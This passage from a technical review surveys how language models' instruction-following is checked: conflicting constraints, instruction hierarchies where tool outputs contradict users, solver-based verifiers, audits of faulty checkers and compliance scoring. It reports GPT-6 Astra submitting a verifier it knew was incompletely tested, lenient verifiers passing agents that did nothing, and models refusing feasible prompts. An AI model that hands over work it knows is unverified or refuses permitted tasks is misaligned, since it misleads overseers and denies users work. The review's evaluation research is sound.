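A more general approach tests the whole set of constraints and then looks for the ones that conflict. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which uses solvers to repair language models' attempts at constraint problems, defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset as a group of constraints that cannot all hold, but could if any one were removed. To find one, a program removes each constraint in turn and puts it back only if its removal made the rest satisfiable. If the set contains the three length rules and the ban on "crisis", removing the ban leaves the set unsatisfiable, so the ban stays out. Removing any one of the length rules makes the rest satisfiable, so all three go back and form the minimal unsatisfiable subset.

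Z3 could then receive the rule "keep at most two of these three". *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea over time. It adds each of a model's answers to a list of commitments, checks the list for consistency after each addition, and isolates any commitments that conflict. The same process could check instructions that build up over a long conversation. In both cases, someone first has to translate the instructions into formulas about sentences and words, which is harder than labelling pairs.

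Soft preferences may be impossible to write as a formula. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in long conversations, tests by trial whether sets of three constraints are compatible. It paired each set with 100 tasks and kept it only if all the LLM judges agreed that the constraints were compatible in at least 70 per cent of those tasks. It then had several models write responses and looked for at least one that the judges unanimously passed on all three constraints. Finding such a response shows that the constraints are compatible, as far as the judges can be trusted, but failing to find one shows only that those models didn't produce it.

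People also misjudge which constraints are impossible to satisfy together. Vasileva lists "each sentence must be longer than the last" and "alternate short and long sentences" as contradictory, but a short sentence followed by a long one satisfies both, and six replies did this. Another supposedly impossible pair requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the one before, and every word to be unique. The proof holds only for two or more sentences, and as worded, a single sentence with no repeated words would comply.

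### Results with and without the solver

IHEval measures how much a model's performance drops when instructions conflict. Its 3,538 examples cover nine tasks, each in three versions. The reference version puts everything into one user message, the aligned version spreads compatible instructions across priority levels, and the conflict version adds a lower-ranked instruction that contradicts a higher-ranked one. In one rule-following example, the system message forbids commas and the user asks for at least three.

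Among the 2024 models Zhang, Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o did best, averaging 91.9 in the reference version and 70.0 under conflict. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 92.3 to 14.0. Among more recent models, *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) found average compliance of 84.6 per cent when a user contradicted the system message, but only 69.6 per cent when a tool's output contradicted the user.

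Yang and colleagues tested their solver on IHEval. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, before any training on the solver's decisions. The last column gives the same model's results when the prompt only asks it to reason step by step.

| Task | No conflict (reference) | Conflict | Conflict, with solver | Conflict, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
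| Rule-following, single turn | 88.4 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rule-following, several turns | 89.8 | 26.6 | 32.6 | 25.2 |
| Language detection | 95.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 39.0 |
| Slack messages (tool use) | 94.0 | 1.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Web pages (tool use) | 79.7 | 1.9 | 36.2 | 39.8 |

On single-turn rules, which are closest to the hard constraints of IFEval, the solver raises the score by 0.3 points out of a possible gain of about 55. If the solver had removed the conflicting instructions and the model had followed the new prompt, the score should have been close to the 84.3 the model reached when the system and user instructions agreed.

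*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three steps at which such a process can fail, which are identifying the relevant instructions, deciding which apply, and acting on the result. It is unclear from Yang and colleagues' scores which step failed here. Missed conflicts alone probably don't explain the result, since GPT-5-mini detected 88 of 100 in their separate test. The splitting rules may have merged conflicting and harmless instructions into one piece, or Qwen may have followed the overruled instruction despite the notice rejecting it. Versions of the model trained on the solver's decisions did better on this task.

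The solver helps far more with tools, but step-by-step reasoning does slightly better on both tool tasks. On the Llama model that Yang and colleagues tested, however, the two methods scored about the same on Slack messages. The solver also lowered Qwen's score from 83.0 to 71.0 when the Slack instructions were compatible, as we would expect if false alarms led it to remove useful instructions.

### How models choose without a ranking

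Yang and colleagues leave out conflicts within one level, such as a user asking for five sentences and also for at least ten, because they consider such conflicts rare in practice. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, call them common in complex prompts. Neither paper shows how often they occur, since ConInstruct's conflicts are artificial. GPT-4o wrote constraints to contradict ones already in 100 detailed instructions, and human annotators corrected what it wrote.

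The annotators had to rewrite some conflicts that turned out to be ambiguous. For example, an email of 150 to 200 words may or may not be "brief", so it is unclear whether an instruction to write that many words conflicts with an instruction to be brief. The same problem would arise if the board example had a ten-word limit and one director thought any summary that short was too abrupt.

ConInstruct tests separately whether models can spot a conflict and whether they mention it. Most of the commercial models did well when asked directly about conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached an average F1 score (which balances missed conflicts against false alarms) of 87.3 per cent, and GPT-4o reached 84.9. But when given instructions with one or two conflicts and not asked to look for them, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflicts in 97.5 per cent of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet asked for clarification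 in 36 per cent of cases and explained how it had resolved the conflict in another 9 per cent.

A model that doesn't point out a conflict still has to choose which constraint to follow. In ConInstruct, models tended to follow the later of two conflicting constraints. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found the opposite within a single message. Across 14 open models, between 72 and 95 per cent of the replies that followed either of two conflicting lines followed the first. The studies used different models, and ConInstruct added its conflicts to instructions averaging 139 words, whereas Laddha and colleagues used short standalone lines. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

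Splitting the two lines across separate messages greatly weakened the first line's advantage, and in most cases reversed it. Placing a policy in the real system message didn't protect it, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on a hierarchy. In tasks about tools and file-writing, the policy won less often there than when Laddha and colleagues sent the same text as a labelled user message. They also show that a model's choices between pairs of instructions don't by themselves determine what it will do when three or more conflict.

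Vasileva tested which constraints 15 models drop when a prompt's constraints cannot all be met. The paper's main count is 444 such prompts, although an appendix gives 57. In one type, the reply must avoid the letter "e" but include the word "telephone". Models included the required words in 73 to 100 per cent of replies to these prompts, and obeyed the letter ban in at most 7 per cent. When a ban on digits conflicted with an instruction to include numbers as digits, models usually obeyed the ban and never followed the other instruction. Adding two to six compatible constraints barely changed the results for the letter-and-word prompts.

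Vasileva interprets these results as priorities, but the scores don't show whether a model chose one instruction over the other or failed to follow both. A model will write "telephone" and break the letter ban if it deliberately decides the word matters more, but also if it never notices the clash and tries to satisfy both instructions. Avoiding a letter is also difficult. Models managed it only 47 per cent of the time when it was the only constraint.

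### Priority, explanation or a question

When instructions have different ranks, following the ranking is a reasonable definition of compliance. It gives the checker a definite A, and it lets a developer's software rely on getting JSON whatever the user types. An explanation may still help the user, but putting it outside the JSON would break the higher-ranked instruction. IHEval allows a short explanation in its loose score, but discourages asking for clarification because doing so treats the two instructions as equals.

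He et al. consider it best to ask the user, and the conflicting instructions they study do have equal priority. Nothing in the prompt shows whether the user wants five sentences or ten, and the user can quickly say which. A rule that later instructions override earlier ones would also give a definite answer. That rule makes sense when someone changes their mind during a conversation, but it is little more than a guess when both demands are in the same paragraph.

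Asking also has drawbacks. When He and colleagues added a prompt telling models to check for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked about 96 of 100 instructions with one conflict, but also about 40 of 100 with none. In an automated process that runs overnight, there may be nobody to answer. The model could then follow a stated tie-break and report what it dropped, or report that the task is impossible and stop. *From Errors to Proofs* treats "infeasible" as a legitimate answer when a solver has identified the conflict. If a user asks for a summary in three 30-word sentences with a limit of 50 words, explaining that the sentences need 90 words is more useful than silently breaking one of the rules.

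On impossible prompts, ordinary verifiers fail both a model that explains the problem and a model that ignores it, because neither meets all the constraints. Verifiers can also apply a constraint to the explanation itself. Under Vasileva's letter ban, 989 of 5,267 failures were replies that called the task infeasible and used the forbidden letter while explaining why. However, such replies don't deserve automatic credit, because about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on feasible prompts were also refusals.

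A benchmark could handle conflicting instructions by adding an instruction for impossible prompts, such as "return JSON with the key 'conflict' and list the incompatible instructions". A program could compare that list with the known minimal conflict, and running the same test on possible prompts would catch models that report false conflicts. The model would need to know about this option in advance, since a user who asked only for a "summary" key has not agreed to receive a "conflict" key instead.

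## Turning an instruction into a check, and the errors this brings

The instructions in the applicable set are in English, so a person or a language model has to read each one and write a condition, ψ, that code can test. If the code has no bugs, it correctly determines whether an output satisfies ψ. But the user asked for an output in φ(I), the set of outputs that really follow the instruction, and the outputs that satisfy ψ may be a different set. An output that satisfies ψ but is outside φ(I) gets a false pass, and one that is in φ(I) but doesn't satisfy ψ gets a false fail.

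Engineers can prove that code implements ψ exactly, but they can't prove that ψ matches the instruction. That proof would require the instruction to be written as a formula too, and the translation into a formula is the step that may be wrong.

### Five ways to count three sentences

Suppose a model answers the board example with valid JSON, and the "summary" text looks like this on screen:

> **Annual results**
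>
> Acme Inc. lost money. Costs rose by 3.5 per cent. The directors recommend two steps:
>
> - close one factory
> - delay the new office

Most readers would probably see three sentences under a heading, the last of which runs into a list. Five simple programs disagree:

| Rule | Count | Verdict on "exactly three" |
|---|---|---|
| Count every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark | 4 | Fail |
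| Count those marks only before a space or at the end of the text | 3 | Pass |
| Count them only before a space and a capital letter, or at the end of the text | 2 | Fail |
| Split the text at the marks that the third rule counts, and count the pieces | 3 | Pass |
| Split at line breaks as well | 6 | Fail |

The second rule gets the correct count of three only because its two errors cancel out. It counts the abbreviation "Inc." as the end of a sentence and misses the last sentence, which has no full stop. The fourth rule comes closest to how a reader would count, but it would split "Dr. Patel resigned" into two sentences. A list of known abbreviations would fix that, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

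Each of these programs does what its rule describes, so none has a bug in the usual sense. Computation can't settle whether a heading is a sentence, so someone has to ask the user or pick a convention and state it.

Benchmark designers make many such choices. Vasileva's software removes headings, bold and italics before checking a reply, but keeps bullet points, tables and code blocks. It scores only the text a model puts between answer tags, or the whole reply if there are no tags. One Gemini model used the tags in only 47 per cent of its replies, so in the rest any reasoning it wrote before its answer counted as part of the answer. Several constraints may also depend on the same count. Vasileva found that a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number, and a miscount by the verifier would also affect all of them.

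Starting from the code can avoid this problem. *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took solutions to programming-contest problems and had a language model describe each one step by step in plain English. The model under test follows the description on given inputs without running code, and a program compares its results with what the code returns. The code is the standard by definition, so any mistranslation is in the English. Five computer scientists among the co-authors compared the descriptions with the code line by line and judged 97 per cent complete and correct. But the instructions average 662 words, and the method only suits people who are free to invent their instructions, not someone who starts with a request in words, such as for a summary for a board.

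### What audits of hand-written checkers found

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built an extended version of IFEval called IFEval++, and found flaws in a small number of the original's test cases. They describe four kinds:

- **A faulty checker.** One prompt required the character "#" at least four times, but the function that did the counting accepted only the letters a to z.
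- **Settings that contradict the prompt.** A prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker's settings required fewer than six, so a model that obeyed was sure to fail.
- **A typo in the prompt.** It asked for exactly six asterisks and showed seven.
- **An impossible prompt.** The model had to repeat a sentence that contained commas, and also avoid commas.

Dong and colleagues fixed the "#" case by changing the checker and the "o" case by rewriting the prompt to fit the settings. Either fix makes a benchmark consistent, but rewriting the prompt would not help a user who wanted six.

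New prompts for IFEval++ were screened for errors by a language model, which read the source code of the checking functions and judged whether each prompt matched it. The model caught 898 of 900 cases with deliberately planted errors.

Inspecting prompts and code this way finds mismatches, but doesn't show how often they change a verdict. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a benchmark of 59 instruction types in Brazilian Portuguese. A person who had not seen the program's verdicts judged 100 cases, of which the program had passed 53 and failed 47. The person and the program agreed on 92. In the other eight, the program wrongly failed a case that the person passed.

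Five of the eight involved bullet lists. The prompt specified only a bullet list, but the checker also required a minimum number of items, which the benchmark's software had picked at random. Two came from the word "nos", which can be a pronoun meaning "us" but in these replies meant "in the". The last reply used a connective that was missing from the checker's word list.

Bonás and colleagues conclude that their published scores are lower bounds. This is a little too strong, because finding no false passes among 53 passes is still compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent. Eight of the 47 fails (17 per cent) were wrong, and these errors lower the scores of weaker models more. At that rate, a model that fails a tenth of its checks would gain about 1.7 points from a perfect checker, and a model that fails half of them would gain 8.5.

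Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, compared 19 verifiers with about 500 hand labels. Eighteen matched the labels exactly, one of them only after a repair. That verifier checks for a title of at most ten words, and it had been treating the marker that opens a code block as a short title. The nineteenth, which checks for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of 15 replies. An earlier pilot audit had reversed 8 per cent of verdicts and led to more lenient rules, such as accepting any bullet symbol.

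Exact agreement is encouraging, but most of these verifiers were tested on only 15 to 31 labels each. A verifier that is wrong about one reply in ten would still match all 15 labels about a fifth of the time. Anand and Chattaraj also warn that their verifiers capture the letter of an instruction and not its intent. In one of their examples, the check for "reference a year" passed a reply because the reply contained "2021". A check like that might well pass "2021 employees" too.

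A checker's conventions can also change a model's score substantially. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, tested small models on 329 Chinese prompts and then audited the checker. On requests that depend on the structure of the answer, more than half of the checker's fail verdicts were wrong. Yuan corrected the checker and also stopped counting punctuation towards length. One model's number of fully compliant answers rose from 186 to 209 under the new checker, although the answers had not changed. When the same model used Yuan's system for repairing non-compliant answers, its score fell from 267 under the old checker to 263 under the new one, partly because the repair system still counted punctuation towards length.

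### Which way checkers err

These audits found mostly false fails, and programs that mark mathematics show a similar pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that when these programs accept an answer they are right at least 99 per cent of the time, but that they accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions they accept 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers. These rates depend heavily on the settings. In one audit the survey cites, four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the correct ones.

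Verifiers for agent benchmarks tend to err in the other direction, by being too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of official verifiers that found errors of both kinds, but mostly leniency. In DeepSWE, a benchmark of software changes, the verifiers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of its changes removed. In τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests, the database comparison for 24 of 146 tasks passed an agent that had done nothing. The verifier for a genetics task deducted no marks for wrongly listed genes, however many the agent included.

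Part of the difference probably comes from what the checkers test. A program that compares an output with one expected form will reject correct answers in other forms, while one that looks for only a few signs of success will accept work that shows those signs but is wrong elsewhere.

Bonás and colleagues sampled actual model replies, while in part of the *Veritas* audit, a language model read a verifier's source code and wrote candidate solutions to test it. The second method is good for finding false passes, but it doesn't show how often ordinary outputs cause them.

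### How NSVIF translates an instruction

Hand-written checkers cover only the instructions that their authors foresaw. Yuan's system is meant to cover more by using fixed rules to pick out requests from whatever a user types. On the two latest tests with new phrasings, the rules found about 70 and 84 per cent of the requests that two annotators agreed on. Requests that the rules miss are not scored. The rules found nothing to check in 25 of the 329 prompts, and those prompts counted as fully compliant.

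NSVIF, the system that Su and colleagues built, has a language model read the instruction instead. On the board example it would work roughly as follows:

1. The model lists the constraints in one sentence each: three sentences (c₁), JSON with the key "summary" (c₂), no "crisis" (c₃), and a suitable tone (c₄).
2. It writes a logical formula that connects them, here c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃ ∧ c₄ ("∧" means "and"), as a program for the solver Z3.
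3. It classifies each constraint. The first three are logic constraints and the tone is a semantic one.
4. It plans each check, setting out what the check takes in, what it returns and how it should behave. It then writes Python code for each logic constraint, and a short prompt for an LLM judge for the tone.
5. The system runs the checks, and Z3 combines their results into a single verdict. If the output fails, the system names the constraint that it violated.

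Z3 adds very little in this example, because it is easy to check whether four values are all true. It helps more when an instruction contains nested conditions, because GPT-4.1, the model Su and colleagues mainly used, often made mistakes when it worked through the logic itself. But whether a heading counts as a sentence depends on the code the model writes in the fourth step, before Z3 runs.

Telling a model which constraint it violated helps it correct its output. Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 retry nine instructions it had failed to follow, this time with NSVIF's explanations. It produced a passing output for all nine in fewer than five rounds. When they told it only that it had failed, three of the nine still had no passing output after 15 rounds. Yuan also found that a general request to try again brought no significant gain. However, NSVIF also decided which outputs passed in the runs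 with explanations, so some of those successes could be false passes.

### NSVIF on 820 labelled outputs

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, VIFBench, to test verifiers rather than the models that write the outputs. It contains 820 instruction-output pairs, each labeled for whether the output complies. The instructions combine two to ten constraints from ten types. Eight are logic types, such as word counts and keywords. The other two are topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose as the least subjective semantic types.

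For the compliant cases, they inspected text from a language model and had the model rewrite it until it met the instruction. For the violating cases, they changed the instruction so that the output broke it. This gave 391 compliant outputs and 429 violating ones. All the verifiers in the table use GPT-4.1:

| Verifier | Violating outputs passed (of 429) | Compliant outputs failed (of 391) | F1 |
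|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 347 | 2 | 69.1 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 41 | 173 | 67.1 |
| Judge that debates in three roles | 117 | 60 | 78.9 |
| NSVIF without code checks | 81 | 49 | 84.0 |
| NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 94.8 |

The plain judge passed 81 per cent of the violating outputs, often because GPT-4.1 estimated the number of words instead of counting them. Its F1 score overstates its performance, because a verifier that passed every output would still score 64.6 on VIFBench. Optimising the judge's prompt mostly replaced false passes with false fails.

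Without code checks, NSVIF still splits the instruction into constraints and combines the results with Z3, but it uses a language model to check every constraint, including word counts. This version scored 15 points higher than the plain judge. Using code for the logic constraints added another 11 points.

Su and colleagues traced the causes of NSVIF's 41 errors. All 23 false passes happened because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the call to the checker, and the altered text complied. Passing the original text directly to the checker should avoid this. Of the 18 false fails, 12 were wrong verdicts on semantic constraints. Four occurred when the model could not produce working code and the system fell back on a judge. One was another copying error, and one came from a constraint the model had invented.

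Only one of the 41 errors came from misreading the instruction. This probably understates the problem, because VIFBench builds its instructions from ready-made constraints with definite values. Few of them are likely to leave open a question like whether headings count, and the labels rest on the same definitions. GPT-4o, a weaker model, did misread some of them. For example, it missed part of an instruction to ignore certain lines when counting words, which led to incorrect checking code.

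With the still smaller GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF scored an F1 of 37.3, compared with 66.6 for the plain judge. GPT-4o-mini listed all the constraints correctly for 734 of the 820 instructions, but misclassified at least one constraint in 508. For example, it treated topics as logic constraints and wrote code that searched for a single word, such as "education". An essay about schools that never used that word would fail.

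F1 again makes the judge look better than it is. The judge classified 54.1 per cent of the outputs correctly, while NSVIF classified 60.4 per cent correctly. The published rates imply that the judge passed about 360 of the 429 violating outputs, and that NSVIF failed about 295 of the 391 compliant ones. Neither is very useful, but NSVIF would still have been the better choice for someone who mainly wanted to stop violations.

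### Newer models as authors of verifiers

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap between NSVIF and a plain judge depended on the model. With DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, the judge scored 76.9 and NSVIF 83.9. Later reasoning models may therefore make better judges than GPT-4.1 did.

Later models also write much better code, but this has not solved the problem of translating instructions into checks. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 agent tasks, such as calling a function correctly, updating a customer's records or fixing a software bug. Each model saw the instruction and the environment, but none of the 4,993 solutions that the verifiers would judge.

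All 19 models' verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2 to 96.3 per cent rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21.1 to 70.2 per cent accepted). Yin and colleagues add the two rates and subtract 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, rejecting 94.6 per cent of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4 per cent of valid ones. On the same scale, the VIFBench results with GPT-4.1 convert to about 90 for NSVIF and 19 for the plain judge.

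That doesn't mean GPT-6 Astra is worse at this than GPT-4.1, because an agent can often complete a task in many ways and a verifier has to allow for all of them. Averaged over the models, the verifiers accepted 79.2 per cent of valid function calls, which leave the least room for variation. They accepted 40.2 per cent of valid code changes, and 27.7 per cent of valid solutions to tasks where the verifier checks the agent's actions or their effects, such as updating records.

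Most of the false fails in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. In the cases they examined closely, the model that wrote the verifier had added a requirement that was not in the task. One banking task required an agent to submit a card application and record a reason for closure. GPT-6 Astra's verifier allowed only listed tools, and the list omitted a harmless lookup of past disputes that the task permitted. All nine valid solutions used the lookup, so the verifier rejected them all.

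GPT-6 Astra had tested this verifier on a solution it had written, but that solution didn't use the lookup. The test also returned a fail, because the model had used up its budget for running code. It wrote that the test was incomplete but submitted the verifier anyway.

In another case, a verifier written by GPT-5.6 Sol required the raw text of a function call to be valid JSON, and rejected all seven valid solutions. The model's own test supplied the call already processed, so the test never reached the faulty check. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high also didn't help much, changing its overall score by +0.5 points in one set-up and by −1.3 in another.

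### The objection that models are verifying models

NSVIF uses language models to check whether language models follow instructions, which Su and colleagues call a fundamental paradox. If a model can't reliably write three sentences, it may not reliably write a test for three sentences either. They reply that NSVIF gives the model small, well-defined tasks, such as classifying a constraint or writing a short program, and leaves the rest to code and the solver.

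The results with GPT-4.1 support this reply. A language model can write a program that counts words more easily than it can count them reliably itself, and the program is just as accurate on long texts. Asking a model whether it has complied is a poor alternative. In one of Yuan's experiments, 18 of the 25 items that a model reported as fixed were not fixed.

But the reply works only if the model can do each of the small tasks. GPT-4o-mini could find the constraints but not classify them, so the code ran correctly but checked the wrong thing. Splitting the work into small tasks also does little to prevent a misreading that affects all of them. If a model treats a heading as a sentence, it will write a counter that includes headings and test it on examples it has labelled the same way. Something similar happened in both agent cases above, where the model's own test left out the feature that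 its verifier wrongly rejected.

People can inspect generated code before they use it, which gives it an advantage over a judge. A developer who attaches the same instruction to thousands of prompts could generate the checker once, correct it and reuse it unchanged. But NSVIF generates its checks for each pair of instruction and output, so nobody is likely to read them.

The developer should also test the checker. Yin and colleagues recommend confirming that it accepts a correct solution, then that it accepts other solutions the task permits. When they screened the existing verifiers for their own benchmark, they discarded 45 of 267 tasks because of defects. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes. One of their screening methods is to alter a single check in the verifier and see whether any verdict changes. If none does, the test cases don't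 exercise that check.

For the board example, the test cases might include a plain three-sentence summary, one that mentions "Dr. Patel", one with four sentences, one that contains "Crisis" with a capital letter, and one with a heading. The developer has to label the last one as a pass or a fail before using it, which means deciding whether the heading counts.

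## From single checks to a compliance score

A verifier's verdict covers one output and one constraint. To compare models, evaluators collect verdicts on many prompts and combine them into a percentage, usually in one of two ways. Suppose a benchmark has m prompts with k constraints each, and s(i, j) is 1 if the output for prompt i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

per-constraint score = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

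all-constraints score = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j)

The per-constraint score is the share of all mk checks that pass. In the all-constraints score, Π multiplies the k verdicts for a prompt, so the prompt scores 0 if any check fails.

Take the three hard constraints of the board example, and suppose two models each summarise four reports:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Report 1, constraints met | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
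| Report 2, constraints met | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Report 3, constraints met | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Report 4, constraints met | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Per-constraint score | 9/12 = 75% | 10/12 = 83% |
| All-constraints score | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |

Model A answered the fourth request with five sentences of plain prose about the crisis. Model B always returned valid JSON without the banned word, but twice wrote four sentences. Model B has the higher per-constraint score and model A the higher all-constraints score, and both rankings are valid. A program that discards every summary that breaks a rule would get more usable ones from model A, though an editor who repairs them by hand may have less work with model B's extra sentences.

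The two scores can also rank real models differently. In Vasileva's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eleventh of 15 models on the per-constraint score (which Vasileva calls "marginal") and third on the whole-prompt score ("strict"). Vasileva attributes this to the replies in which Gemini left out the answer tags, which tended to fail all their constraints together, as model A's fourth report did.

Part of the swap probably comes from weighting. Vasileva's overall per-constraint score pools all the checks, so a prompt with twelve constraints counts twelve times as much as a prompt with one, whereas the all-constraints score counts each prompt once. Gemini passed 90.5 per cent of checks on prompts with one constraint and 17.9 per cent on prompts with twelve, so pooling the checks hurts it. Comparing the scores at a fixed number of constraints avoids this problem. (Evaluators must also decide how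 to count conditional instructions that were never triggered.)

A score that gives credit for near misses measures compliance even less accurately. Vasileva's software also records partial credit, so writing 48 words when the prompt asked for 50 earns 0.96. When told not to repeat any word, models averaged 78.6 per cent of the credit but met the constraint only 28.4 per cent of the time.

### How failures compound

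The per-constraint score alone doesn't determine the all-constraints score. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts with eight constraints each and passes 90 per cent of the 800 checks. Its all-constraints score could be as low as 20 per cent, if the 80 failures fall in 80 different prompts, or as high as 90 per cent, if they all fall in the same ten.

If failures are independent, the chance of full compliance lies in between. When a model meets each of k constraints with probability p, and meeting one doesn't change its chance of meeting another, it meets all k with probability pᵏ. For eight constraints, each met 90 per cent of the time, that is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. To comply fully with 90 per cent of such prompts, a model with independent failures would have to meet each constraint 98.7 per cent of the time.

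Vasileva measured this in practice by giving 15 models prompts with one to twelve constraints. A generator drew the constraints from 36 program-checked types, excluding combinations it recognised as impossible. The ranges for values such as word counts stayed the same however many constraints a prompt had, so prompts with more constraints did not get harder versions of each one.

The average per-constraint rate for k constraints closely follows

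72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added constraint thus leaves the models with about 92 per cent of their previous rate. Vasileva fitted this curve on prompts with one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The all-constraints score falls much faster:

| Constraints in the prompt | Per-constraint score | All-constraints score |
|---|---|---|
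| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.5, the best model tested, first fell below 50 per cent on the all-constraints score at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus did so at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer. Stronger models have appeared since, so these thresholds are probably too low for the best current systems.

The results also depend on the test settings. Vasileva let Claude 4.7 Opus write up to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the other models up to 4,096. With the smaller limit, Claude ranked tenth instead of second. DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five in a follow-up test with a higher limit.

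The averages also hide large differences between constraints. Models almost always wrote exactly the required number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so only 54 per cent of the time across all prompts. Their success rate at avoiding a given word fell only from 98 to 90 per cent. If the board example failed in a long prompt, the sentence count would be the more likely cause.

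### Why the product rule predicts too little

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that the all-constraints score is therefore approximately the product of the per-constraint rates. The published averages don't fit this well. At eight constraints, the predicted score is 0.407⁸, or about 0.08 per cent, roughly a seventieth of the 5.7 per cent observed.

Averaging over models of different strength explains some of the gap. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met each constraint 80.2 per cent of the time, so it would meet all eight about 17 per cent of the time if its failures were independent. DeepSeek V4 Pro met each 12.1 per cent of the time, so on the same assumption it would almost never meet all eight. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5 per cent, about three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. This is much higher than the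 average rate raised to the eighth power, but only about a quarter of the observed figure.

Constraints of unequal difficulty can also raise the all-constraints score above the figure predicted from the average pass rate, but only if the easy ones tend to appear together. Suppose half the constraints have a 90 per cent pass rate and half have 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, which predicts a score of 0.5⁸, or 0.4 per cent, on prompts with eight constraints. If half the prompts contain eight easy constraints and the other half eight hard ones, the score is about 21.5 per cent. If every prompt contains four of each, it is below 0.01 per cent. Drawing different constraint types at random can't raise the expected score above the predicted figure, and usually lowers it slightly.

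Vasileva's screening rejected about 82 per cent of sets of eight constraints, so the draws were not purely random, and the surviving sets may group easy types together. But when Vasileva sorted prompts by difficulty, the easy and hard thirds had both reached about 1.5 per cent by nine to twelve constraints, so grouping probably has little effect at eight.

The gap also appears within single models. In prompts with six constraints, GPT-5.5 met each constraint 85.8 per cent of the time. If meeting one constraint were independent of meeting the others, it would have met all six in about 40 per cent of prompts. It did so in at least 50 per cent, since its all-constraints score first fell below half at seven constraints. For Claude 4.7 Opus at five constraints, the same calculation gives 33 per cent, and the actual score was again at least 50 per cent.

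So failures must cluster. Vasileva's evidence that constraints fail almost independently is φ, the correlation between two constraints, which is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always pass or fail together. φ averaged 0.067 across 601 pairs, and just over half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. A correlation of 0.067 hardly matters for two constraints, but a prompt with eight constraints contains 28 pairs. If every pair has that correlation, the chance of meeting all eight rises from 0.08 to about 0.5 per cent under the beta-binomial model, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no outcomes. When the same calculation is done separately for each language model, the average is about 2.7 per cent.

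Missing answer tags could account for most of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often omitted the tags. If each of their replies to eight-constraint prompts had met either every constraint or none, these two models would raise the average by as much as 2.8 points, bringing the estimate close to 5.7 per cent. This is an upper limit, since they surely met only some of the constraints in some replies.

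Vasileva reports that models beat the independence prediction on prompts with up to eleven constraints, by about 4 points at eight constraints, and calls the excess a base-rate artifact. That must be right at one constraint, where the excess is 26 points, because a lone constraint has nothing to be correlated with. The prediction there seems to use pass rates averaged over prompts of every length, which are much lower than the rates on one-constraint prompts. But that average, 42.8 per cent, is close to the 40.7 per cent for prompts with eight constraints, so the averaging can't explain much of the excess at eight.

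Vasileva infers that developers can delay the collapse only by making models satisfy each constraint more reliably. But if failures share causes, one fix can improve compliance with several constraints. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, have a correlation of 0.50, because both depend on the number of sentences.

### Two meanings of independence

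Anand and Chattaraj reached a different conclusion about interference when they gave three models between one and twenty instructions at once. They tested all 231 pairs of their 22 program-checked instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy. Of the other 216, about 12 per cent failed together significantly more often than the instructions' individual rates predicted, although the printed confidence interval, 4.6 to 11.6 per cent, ends just below that figure. One model never combined exactly five bullet points with a section headed "Assumptions", although the two instructions are compatible.

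The two studies use "independent" differently. Anand and Chattaraj test whether the chance of meeting two constraints together is lower than the product of their individual rates. Vasileva's φ measures whether, in prompts that contain both constraints, failing one makes failing the other more likely. If each constraint becomes harder to meet when another is present, but the failures are unrelated to each other, φ is zero and Anand and Chattaraj would still record a conflict. Vasileva's falling per-constraint rate shows that constraints do become harder to meet when others are present. An average over hundreds of pairs can also hide a few strong conflicts.

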